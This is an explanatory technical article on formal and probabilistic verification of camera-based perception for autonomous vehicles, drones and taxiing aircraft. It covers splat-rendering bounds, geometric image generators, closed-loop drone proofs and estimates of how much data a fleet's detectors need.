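1. It expresses each blob's centre in the camera's coordinates, R(μ − T), where R is the camera's orientation and T its position.
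2. It projects the blob onto the image, where it becomes a soft ellipse with centre μ′ and covariance Σ′.
3. It computes the ellipse's opacity at the pixel, a = o · exp(−½ (u − μ′)ᵀ Σ′⁻¹ (u − μ′)).
4. It sorts the blobs by depth and adds up a · c for all of them, multiplying each term by (1 − a) for every blob in front.

Li and colleagues replace the single pose in step 1 with a range of poses and carry linear bounds through the remaining steps, as verifiers do through the layers of a network.

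For example, suppose a white blob is 10 m ahead of a camera, in front of asphalt with a brightness of 0.3. The camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and may shift sideways by up to 1 cm in either direction, which moves the blob's centre by up to one pixel in the image. The blob has a standard deviation of 2 pixels and an opacity of 0.9 at its centre. A pixel that starts 2 pixels from the centre ends up between 1 and 3 pixels away, where the blob's opacity is between 0.29 and 0.79. The pixel's brightness is therefore between 0.50 and 0.86.

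Step 3 is one of two steps that need special treatment. It inverts a matrix, and for a long, thin blob the inverse is extremely sensitive to small changes in that matrix. In an example from Li and colleagues, the entries of Σ′ varied by about 1%, but one entry of the inverse could be anything from 38 to 52. They approximate the inverse with a series around the middle of the range, which gives tighter bounds than the textbook formula. Retraining the scene with a penalty on thin blobs tightened the bounds further.

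Depth order causes the other difficulty. *Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same main title, gives an example with two white blobs whose opacities are 0.8 and 0.5. One is always a metre behind the other, and the pixel's brightness is always 0.9. If the software bounds the two depths separately while the camera moves back and forth, it can't tell which blob is in front. It then bounds the brightness between 0.6 and 1.2, and the upper bound is brighter than white. Comparing blobs in pairs solves this, because the difference between the two depths is one metre wherever the camera is, so the order is certain.

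### How tight the bounds are

Li and colleagues measure looseness by the gap, which is the distance between a pixel's lower and upper colours, averaged over the image. A gap of 0 means the colours are known exactly, and 1.73 means every pixel could be anything from black to white. The last column gives the gap they found by rendering random poses from the range. The true gap lies between the values in the last two columns.

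| Scene | Camera range | Image size | Time | Proven gap | Sampled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy bulldozer | Yaw, 17° | 80 × 80 | 138 min | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Avenue of pine trees | 10 m along one axis | 72 × 72 | 82 min | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Simulated airport | 0.5 m along all axes | 160 × 160 | 20 min | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Real tree stump | 0.002 units along all axes | 200 × 200 | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 |
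| OSM, a converted mesh scene | 1 cm and 0.06°, all axes | 48 × 48 | 143 s | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| OSM, a converted mesh scene | 2 cm and 0.11°, all axes | 48 × 48 | 145 s | 1.19 | 0.07 |

(Photographs alone do not fix a scene's scale, so the stump's range is in the model's own units.)

The last four rows include camera height, and the last two also include pitch. About 25 pieces of ±0.11° would take an hour to cover the ±2.8° of pitch calculated earlier, but with a gap of 1.19, the limits allow many pixels to take almost any colour. Using smaller pieces reduces the gap slowly. For the pine trees, doubling the pieces from 100 to 200 lowered it only from 0.47 to 0.41 and increased the time from 48 to 82 minutes.

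Ji and colleagues extended the method to neural radiance fields, which gave tighter bounds than splats in most of their tests. They report an over-approximation error of up to 3% in their abstract, but that figure does not hold for every scene. For a 2 m movement along the avenue of pine trees, the proven gap was 0.23 and the sampled gap was 0.06.

### Networks verified on the bounded images

Ji and colleagues also passed the bounded images to a verifier and tested three kinds of network. They divided each camera movement into small pieces and tried to verify the network on each piece separately. The table shows the share of pieces on which sampling found no error and the share on which they verified the network.

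| Task | Object | Scene model | Camera movement | No error found | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object | Aeroplane | Splats | Full circle, 40 m away | 96.0% | 74.5% |
| Name the object | Car | Splats | Full circle, 8 m away | 96.3% | 76.7% |
| Name the object | Truck | Splats | Full circle, 4 m away | 71.8% | 31.9% |
| Name the object | Car | Radiance field | Full circle, 4 m away | 75.9% | 42.1% |
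| Estimate position | Truck | Splats | 1 m shift | 37.6% | 22.2% |
| Estimate position | Truck | Radiance field | 2 m shift | 75.1% | 70.0% |
| Detect the object | Truck | Splats | 1 m shift | 47.2% | 42.4% |
| Detect the object | Truck | Radiance field | 1.5 m shift | 100% | 71.0% |

For the car made of splats, the circle is divided into 62,832 pieces, each covering 0.006° or about 0.8 mm of camera travel. The proofs took 15 hours. Sampling found real errors in 3.7% of the pieces, and another 19.6% remain undecided. The guarantee therefore covers about three quarters of the circle, in many separate arcs.

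The position test comes closest to what a vehicle needs, because it compares the estimated position with the true one. It allows an error of 20%, which is 1.6 m for a truck 8 m away. The detection test is weaker because it only requires a box whose confidence exceeds a threshold (0.12 for the radiance fields), so a confident box in the wrong place would pass.

The circling camera stayed at a fixed height, and the other tests shifted the camera without tilting it. Covering ±5 cm of height and ±2.8° of pitch in steps as fine as those used around the car would take about 122,000 pieces, or 28 hours for a single viewpoint. That is probably an underestimate, because a tilt moves the whole image, while a camera circling an object keeps it in the middle.

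Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they bound each pixel separately. This allows impossible images, as in the earlier example of the sliding line, and is part of why the bounds are loose.

### Does the model contain the real photograph?

All these proofs concern images rendered from the model. Li and colleagues confirmed that randomly rendered views stayed within their bounds, but they rendered those views from the same splats, so the test checks the software and not the realism of the images. Ji and colleagues list the accuracy of the reconstruction as an assumption. Their published image-quality scores imply a typical error per pixel of about 11 grey levels out of 255 for the car and 29 for a garden reconstructed from real photographs. Moving the camera by 0.8 mm changes the picture of the car by far less than 11 grey levels, so each proof covers a change much smaller than the reconstruction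 error it excludes.

One could widen the bounds until they also contain the real photograph. *View-Structured Conformal Prediction for 3D Gaussian Splatting* (Chu, Pan and Shi, 2026) measures how much widening that takes. Suppose nine photographs are left out of the reconstruction. For each, software finds how wide the colour intervals around the rendering must be to contain 90% of the pixels, then uses the largest of the nine widths. The probability that a tenth photograph from the same source needs wider intervals is at most one in ten.

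The software calibrates its intervals by photograph rather than by pixel. On 13 real scenes, intervals calibrated on all pixels together contained 89.9% of the pixels, but only 61.4% of the photographs had at least 90% of their pixels inside. Calibrating by photograph raised that share to about 92%. However, a photograph that meets the 90% threshold may still have up to a tenth of its pixels outside their intervals, and a proof about a network requires all of them to be inside.

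The intervals are also wide. *QuantileGS* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper limit for the colour error at each pixel, averaged over the three colour channels. On nine real scenes, the limits averaged 24 grey levels and held for 92% of the pixels. That average is at least three times the usual allowance in verification work on images, so adding such a margin would make many proofs fail even if the camera did not move.

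Both calibration methods assume that new views resemble the calibration photographs. If the recording car carried its camera at 1.4 m, its photographs do not show how large the error is in a view rendered from 1.6 m. Calibrating the higher view requires photographs taken from that height, which a manufacturer could get by mounting a second camera on the same car.

### Moving traffic and changed light

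A reconstruction also shows the street as it was on the day of the recording, and since then a parked car may have left or a cyclist may have arrived. Li and colleagues can vary the scene as well as the camera. In one test they let two trees shift by up to a metre, and in another they varied the trees' colour. A similar range could cover a parked car standing slightly further forward, provided somebody has marked which blobs belong to it, but it cannot add a pedestrian who is not in the model.

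Changes in lighting are harder to cover. Ji and colleagues varied the hue and saturation of whole scenes, which does not capture how a low sun moves shadows and brightens some surfaces more than others. Each of their splats also has the same colour from every viewing direction, so the bounded images leave out reflections on a wet road or a windscreen, which shift when the camera rises.

A trained network can also generate the images. Earlier generators take the vehicle's state and a list of random numbers that represent everything else in the picture. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) argues that these numbers have no physical meaning, so their limits must be wide and allow far too many images. Its generator produces exactly one image for each state, which makes the set of images smaller but leaves no allowance for shadows or dirt that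 the state does not describe. Training brings the generated images close to the originals but does not prove that the set contains the originals.

### An image generator made from geometry

Santa Cruz and colleagues consider only flat objects whose exact shape is known, so they need neither a reconstruction nor a trained generator. They describe a sign as a few polygons and project the corners with the pinhole formula. For each pixel, they calculate a cross product with every edge of a polygon. If the cross products are all positive or all negative, the pixel lies inside the polygon and becomes white. These operations form a network-like structure whose weights are set by the camera and the sign rather than learned.

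A second network, the encoder, learns to recover the pose from such images. Its error bound starts from a grid of poses:

error ≤ (δ + η)(L_g · L_e + 1) + ε

Here ε is the encoder's largest error at any grid pose and η is the grid spacing. L_g limits how fast the generated image changes with the pose, and L_e limits how fast the encoder's output changes with the image. Any pose lies within η of a grid pose, where the error is at most ε. Moving from that grid pose to the actual pose changes the correct output by up to η and the encoder's output by up to L_g · L_e · η. The term δ accounts for different poses that produce the same image.

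| | Slow-vehicle sign | Runway markings, scale model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 36 × 41 cm | 30 × 10 cm |
| Distance from the camera | 0.35–1.5 m | 1.2–4 m |
| Range parallel to the surface | 90 × 73 cm | 120 × 120 cm |
| Largest rotations about the three axes | 45°, 20°, 16° | 20°, 15°, 20° |
| Largest error on the grid (ε) | 375 mm, 16.0° | 1,963 mm, 24.5° |
| Stated bound | 434 mm, 21.8° | 2,033 mm, 31.5° |

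The camera could not reach all three maximum rotations at once. The ranges of height and pitch are much wider than the changes a bent bracket or a full boot would cause.

The bound for the runway markings is too large to be useful. A program that ignored the image and always answered with the middle of the range would be off by at most about 1.64 m in straight-line distance and 20°. For the sign, the same program could be off by up to 82 cm and 45°, so that bound is informative. Typical errors are much smaller, with a median of 57 mm and 1.7° for the sign. IPPE, a classical geometric method, reached a median of 3.8 mm, but it found a pose for only 86% of the views and was sometimes off by as much as 79°.

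The derivation also has a gap. Santa Cruz and colleagues set L_g to 1 in their calculations. With distances in millimetres, this assumes that moving the camera by 1 mm changes at most one pixel. But in a 640 × 480 image taken from 1 m away, that movement shifts the sign by half a pixel and flips roughly 200 pixels along its edges. Because pixels jump between black and white, no finite L_g holds for very small movements. It is better to read the stated bound as the largest measured error plus a safety margin. A limit on how much the image can change within one grid step would repair the argument, though it might increase the bound.

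The synthetic tests do not show whether the bound holds for poses that are not on the grid where ε was measured. All 500,000 test errors per object were within the bound, but the test poses came from that grid, so no error could have exceeded the bound. Ladner and colleagues avoid this problem by using boxes of poses.

### Tests with a real event camera

Santa Cruz and colleagues recorded real images with an event camera and measured the true poses with a motion-capture system. The corners of the slow-vehicle sign differed by at most about 3 pixels between the generated and recorded images, at 640 × 480. This comparison directly tests whether the generator matches reality, but only at the poses they photographed. The splat proofs rely on an average quality score instead.

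The abstract states that pose estimates from real images of a traffic sign agreed with the certified bound, but the experiments include no error figures for them. The detailed results are for the runway markings among other objects. The camera recorded 1,320 frames while its distance and one offset each varied by 20 cm and one angle varied by 11°. Santa Cruz and colleagues show 12 of these frames, all with errors inside the bound.

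Santa Cruz and colleagues exclude large objects in front of the sign and general changes in lighting, since either can alter more pixels than their guarantee covers. They averaged ten recordings of a tenth of a second each to get clean black-and-white images of the sign. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 m during that one second of recording, so a vehicle would need a faster way to clean up the image.

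## Safety guarantees for the whole driving loop

A driving system acts on what its perception network reports, then takes its next image from wherever that action has brought it. Whether an error does harm depends on this loop. Suppose a car is y metres from the centre of its lane, the network reports y + e, and each steering decision removes a share k of the reported offset. The next offset is then

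(1 − k)y − ke

If e always stays between −ε and ε, the initial offset fades and the car ends up within ε of the centre. The errors do not accumulate, because each new image shows the result of the last correction. However, a constant error does not average out, which is why the miscalibrated vehicle in the lane-keeping example settled 40 cm to one side.

Errors accumulate when new images don't correct them. If snow hides the lane lines for three seconds and a car at 20 m/s holds a course that is wrong by 1°, it drifts by about a metre. Other errors can't be corrected in time. A car that travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop. If its camera, 1.4 m above the road, has tilted down by an unnoticed 1°, an obstacle that it computes to be 25 m away is only 19 m away. If the car starts braking at that point, it hits the obstacle at about 35 km/h. The same 6 m overestimate would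 be harmless if the obstacle were 100 m away.

### Checking every path through a 3D scene

In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Habeeb, Deka and colleagues checked every path that a simulated road-following drone could take from any starting point in a 1 cm cube. From each point, the drone has to reach a target about 10 m ahead without hitting any of the coloured triangles that make up the scene. Its camera takes 49-by-49-pixel images. A network with three convolutional and two fully connected layers uses each image to choose left, straight or right, and the drone moves that way until the next image.

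The method relies on the fact that a small camera movement can leave a digital image unchanged. As long as every corner of every triangle stays in the same pixel, the network receives the same image and produces the same output, so one run covers the whole region of camera positions where this holds. Detailed scenes have too many such regions to check. For a scene with 5,187 edges, the software took more than nine hours to find just 22 of the regions inside the starting cube.

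A year later, Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, in *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the separate images with one interval image, which gives a range of colours for each pixel. The procedure has five steps:

1. For each triangle, find the pixels it may cover from anywhere in the region, and its range of depths there.
2. At each pixel, discard triangles that are certainly hidden behind another, and combine the colours of the rest.
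3. Use the verifier α,β-CROWN to find every direction the network could choose for an image within these ranges.
4. Move the whole region in each possible direction, check the space it sweeps through for collisions, and repeat until it reaches the target.
5. If there is a collision, trace it back, split the region where the path branched, and repeat the analysis with narrower colour ranges to find out whether the collision is real.

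Suppose a red triangle is 10 m away and a green one 20 m away. A pixel that the red triangle covers from every position is red. If the red triangle covers the pixel from only some positions, the pixel's range has to include both colours.

The table shows some of the scenes that Habeeb and colleagues proved safe. Each region has three possible directions. The warehouse test used a line-following robot with a similar network.

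| Scene | Edges | Distance | Regions | Directions ruled out | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple road | 36 | 10.5 m | 12 | 24 of 36 | 3 min |
| Buildings | 5,187 | 6.5 m | 12 | 23 of 36 | 48 min |
| Pine trees | 11,091 | 6.5 m | 9 | 18 of 27 | 64 min |
| Warehouse | 50,376 | 10.5 m | 218 | 81 of 654 | 36 h |
| London streets | 68,400 | 10.5 m | 403 | 0 of 1,209 | 82 h |

In the pine tree scene, the analysis left exactly one possible direction per region, so the proof depends on what the network does. In the London scene, it ruled out none of the three directions (left, straight and right). The drone is safe there because no sequence of these directions leads to a collision within 10.5 m, so the proof would hold for any network that chooses among them. The larger scenes are therefore weak evidence that the method can verify a network in realistic surroundings.

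The distances are also short. A car at 50 km/h covers 10.5 m in less than a second, and none of the five attempts at 25.5 m finished within 20 hours. Only the vehicle moves in the scenes. Habeeb and colleagues cite earlier track tests as evidence that simulation is informative. According to their 2023 study, 93.3% of the behaviours that were safe in simulation were also safe on the real track.

### The mounting as an unknown constant

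The drone's camera changes position as it flies but always points in the same direction. The steering commands have no vertical part, so a drone that starts 4 mm higher stays 4 mm higher. Each proof from a 1 cm cube of starting positions therefore covers an unknown, constant camera height within a range of 1 cm. In one scene that had been proved safe, enlarging the cube to 3 cm led to a real collision. The cube grew in all three directions, so height may not have been the cause.

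A general mounting error κ could enter the proof as an extra part of the state that never changes:

κ(next step) = κ(this step)

The image then depends on both the vehicle's position and κ. The collision check uses the position of the vehicle's body, which doesn't change when a bracket bends. Habeeb and colleagues explain that including orientation would increase the state from three numbers to six, and in 2024 they still listed it as future work.

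Because κ is constant, a verifier can divide its range of possible values into slices and repeat the whole check for each one. In the drone's camera, 0.1° of pitch shifts the image by about 0.16 rows, roughly as much as a 1 cm change in height shifts an object 5 m away, so slices of 0.1° should be manageable. Covering ±1° of pitch would take 20 slices, or about 16 hours for the buildings scene if each slice took as long as the original proof. At that rate, covering the same range of pitch, yaw and roll together would take 8,000 slices and about nine months.

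The slices have to stay separate from start to finish. If the verifier merged them after each step, the proof would still be sound, but it would also have to cover drives in which the camera points up in one image and down in the next, which a bent bracket cannot cause. Merging is appropriate for the tilt during braking, which does change from image to image.

### Verifying only the last layers

The drone's network is much smaller than those in cars. For Audi's waypoint network, *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* verifies only the layers closest to the output, rather than starting from the pixels. The researchers trained a small classifier to recognise a right-hand bend from the neuron values in one of those layers. They also recorded each neuron's lowest and highest values over the training images, which came from a stretch of the German A9 motorway in varying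 weather and lanes.

A solver then searched for any combination of neuron values within those limits for which the classifier detects a right-hand bend and the remaining layers output a suggestion to steer far left. It found none, which proves the property under the study's assumptions. Limits on single neurons were often too loose, so in some cases the researchers also limited the difference between the values of neighbouring neurons. They could not prove the stronger property that the network never suggests driving straight on in a right-hand bend, and they suspect the network itself is at fault.

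The proof depends on two assumptions. The neuron values must stay within the recorded limits, so a monitor has to check them for every image during driving and give a warning if they do not. The classifier must also recognise every right-hand bend, including those it has never seen. If it misses 2% of them, the proof does not cover that 2%, and no monitor can detect this. The classifier failed for some conditions. It recognised vehicles in neighbouring lanes little better than chance, probably because the last layers had already discarded that information.

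A moved camera can satisfy both assumptions and still cause a wrong turn. If the camera turns a few degrees to the left, a straight road runs off to the right in the image. The neuron values may look normal, because the motorway recordings also contain roads that bend right. The network then avoids steering left, as it should for a right bend, even though the real road is straight.

### Replacing the network with its error rates

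Another approach treats the camera and network as a single component that makes errors at measured rates. It works for networks of any size. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, applied it to emergency braking in the CARLA simulator, with the object detector YOLO11:

1. They divided the distance to the obstacle into bins and counted how often YOLO11 detected the obstacle in each.
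2. They replaced each detection rate with a confidence interval. For all N intervals to hold together with confidence 1 − α, each needs a confidence of 1 − α/N.
3. They widened the intervals, because the detection rate also changes within a bin. A smooth curve fitted to all the data provided an estimate of that change.
4. They combined the intervals with equations for speed and braking. PRISM, a program that analyses probabilistic models, then computed the lowest and highest probability of a collision.

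The error rates came from 500 slow approaches to a stationary Toyota Prius, which produced 181,000 data points. Cleaveland and colleagues then let the braking system control the car in 500 further runs, each starting 50 m away at 20 m/s. The car crashed in 330 of them, so the true probability of a crash was probably between 62% and 70%. The computed range contained that whole interval for every bin width they tried. A simpler model that used the measured rates without confidence intervals never gave a range that contained the true probability.

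The method thus correctly predicted the failures of a poor braking system. Its guarantee requires the fitted curve to capture all the change within each bin, which is assumed and not proved. YOLO11 reports only whether an obstacle is present, and the braking rule uses the car's true distance from it. If the distance came from a camera that might be tilted, the model would need error rates for the distance estimates too.

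### Errors that persist from one image to the next

An average error rate can hide the conditions in which a network fails. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) measured separate error rates on bright and dark images for TaxiNet, a Boeing network that helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a taxiway. TaxiNet put the aircraft's heading in the right one of three ranges for 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. Over 40 steps, the worst-case probability of straying too far from the centreline was 3.0% in bright light and 55.1% in the dark. Pooling the two sets of data gave 30.7%, which greatly overstates the risk in bright light and understates it in the dark.

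Pooling is even more misleading for camera mountings, because a vehicle keeps its mounting for the whole journey. Suppose a fleet's detector misses an obstacle in 10% of images. A model that draws a new error for each image from the fleet's average would put the probability of five misses in a row at one in 100,000. But if all the misses come from the one vehicle in ten whose camera is so badly aimed that it misses every time, the probability is one in ten.

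A separate model for each mounting avoids this mistake. Watson and colleagues also prove a rule for long journeys. If the probability of failure in one stretch is at most ε, and the conditions assumed at the start hold again at the end, the probability over k stretches is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For TaxiNet in bright light, the rule's conditions have been proved for ε = 1% over stretches of 20 steps. After 100 stretches, the limit is 63%, although the true probability may be much lower. If bright and dark stretches can follow each other in any order, ε must cover both and rises to 30.6%. A vehicle's sensor mounting does not alternate like this, so each vehicle can use the ε for its own mounting.

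### Testing an old model against a new camera

Error rates measured at one camera height do not hold at another, as GUP Net's loss of precision in CARLA showed. A manufacturer that changes the camera mounting therefore needs to know whether its existing safety model still applies.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, developed a test of whether a model of perception errors still applies in a new environment. Like Cleaveland and colleagues, they build the model from intervals of error rates. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that the new error rates lie inside those intervals. Suppose the model allows a miss rate of 5% to 10% at a certain distance. If the new camera misses 8 of 100 obstacles at that distance, and all miss rates seemed equally likely beforehand,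 the probability that its true miss rate lies in the interval is about 62%. If it misses 20, the probability is about 0.1%.

Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that moves towards a waypoint and receives noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. The original model used 200 estimates for each of 576 squares of the map, or 115,200 in total. The result was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four new sets of 1,000 runs with unchanged noise, and zero in ten sets with a constant offset added to the estimates. Even the smallest of these offsets cut the agent's success rate from 100% to about 50%. The researchers left out smaller offsets because they could not establish whether the old model still applied, so the test's sensitivity to slight changes is unknown. The comparison did not use camera images.

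They report a single figure, the median over all the squares, but their theorem is for their most conservative method. The difference matters when a camera is tilted without anyone noticing, because the tilt distorts long distances far more than short ones. If most of the squares, or distance bins, are close to the vehicle, the median could stay high while the model is badly wrong at long range. Using the lowest value instead would expose the long-range errors, but it requires plenty of data in every bin.

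### Data for a fleet with several mountings

The confidence intervals make it possible to estimate how much data a fleet would need. Suppose a manufacturer wants to show, with 95% confidence overall, that its detector misses an obstacle in at most 1% of images in each of ten distance bins. If the detector misses nothing during the tests, the number of independent images needed in each bin is

n = ln(N/0.05) / −ln(0.99)

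where N is the total number of intervals. Successive images from one approach look much alike, so it is safer to count each approach as one independent image per bin.

| Conditions to cover | Intervals | Approaches per condition | Total approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mounting | 10 | 528 | 528 |
| Three camera heights | 30 | 637 | 1,911 |
| Three heights, pitch within ±2.8° in steps of 0.5° | 360 | 884 | 31,824 |

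These are minimums. A single miss in a bin would raise the number of approaches needed there from 528 to about 740. The approaches must also vary in road, weather and obstacle type as much as real driving does, and the intervals must be wider to allow for changes within each pitch step.

Known differences between vehicle models are therefore manageable, since each new camera height adds a few hundred approaches. Unnoticed tilt adds many more because it multiplies the number of conditions. If the vehicle measured its pitch to within 0.3° and rotated each image to compensate, two steps of pitch would be enough for each height, and the total would fall from 31,824 approaches to 4,236.
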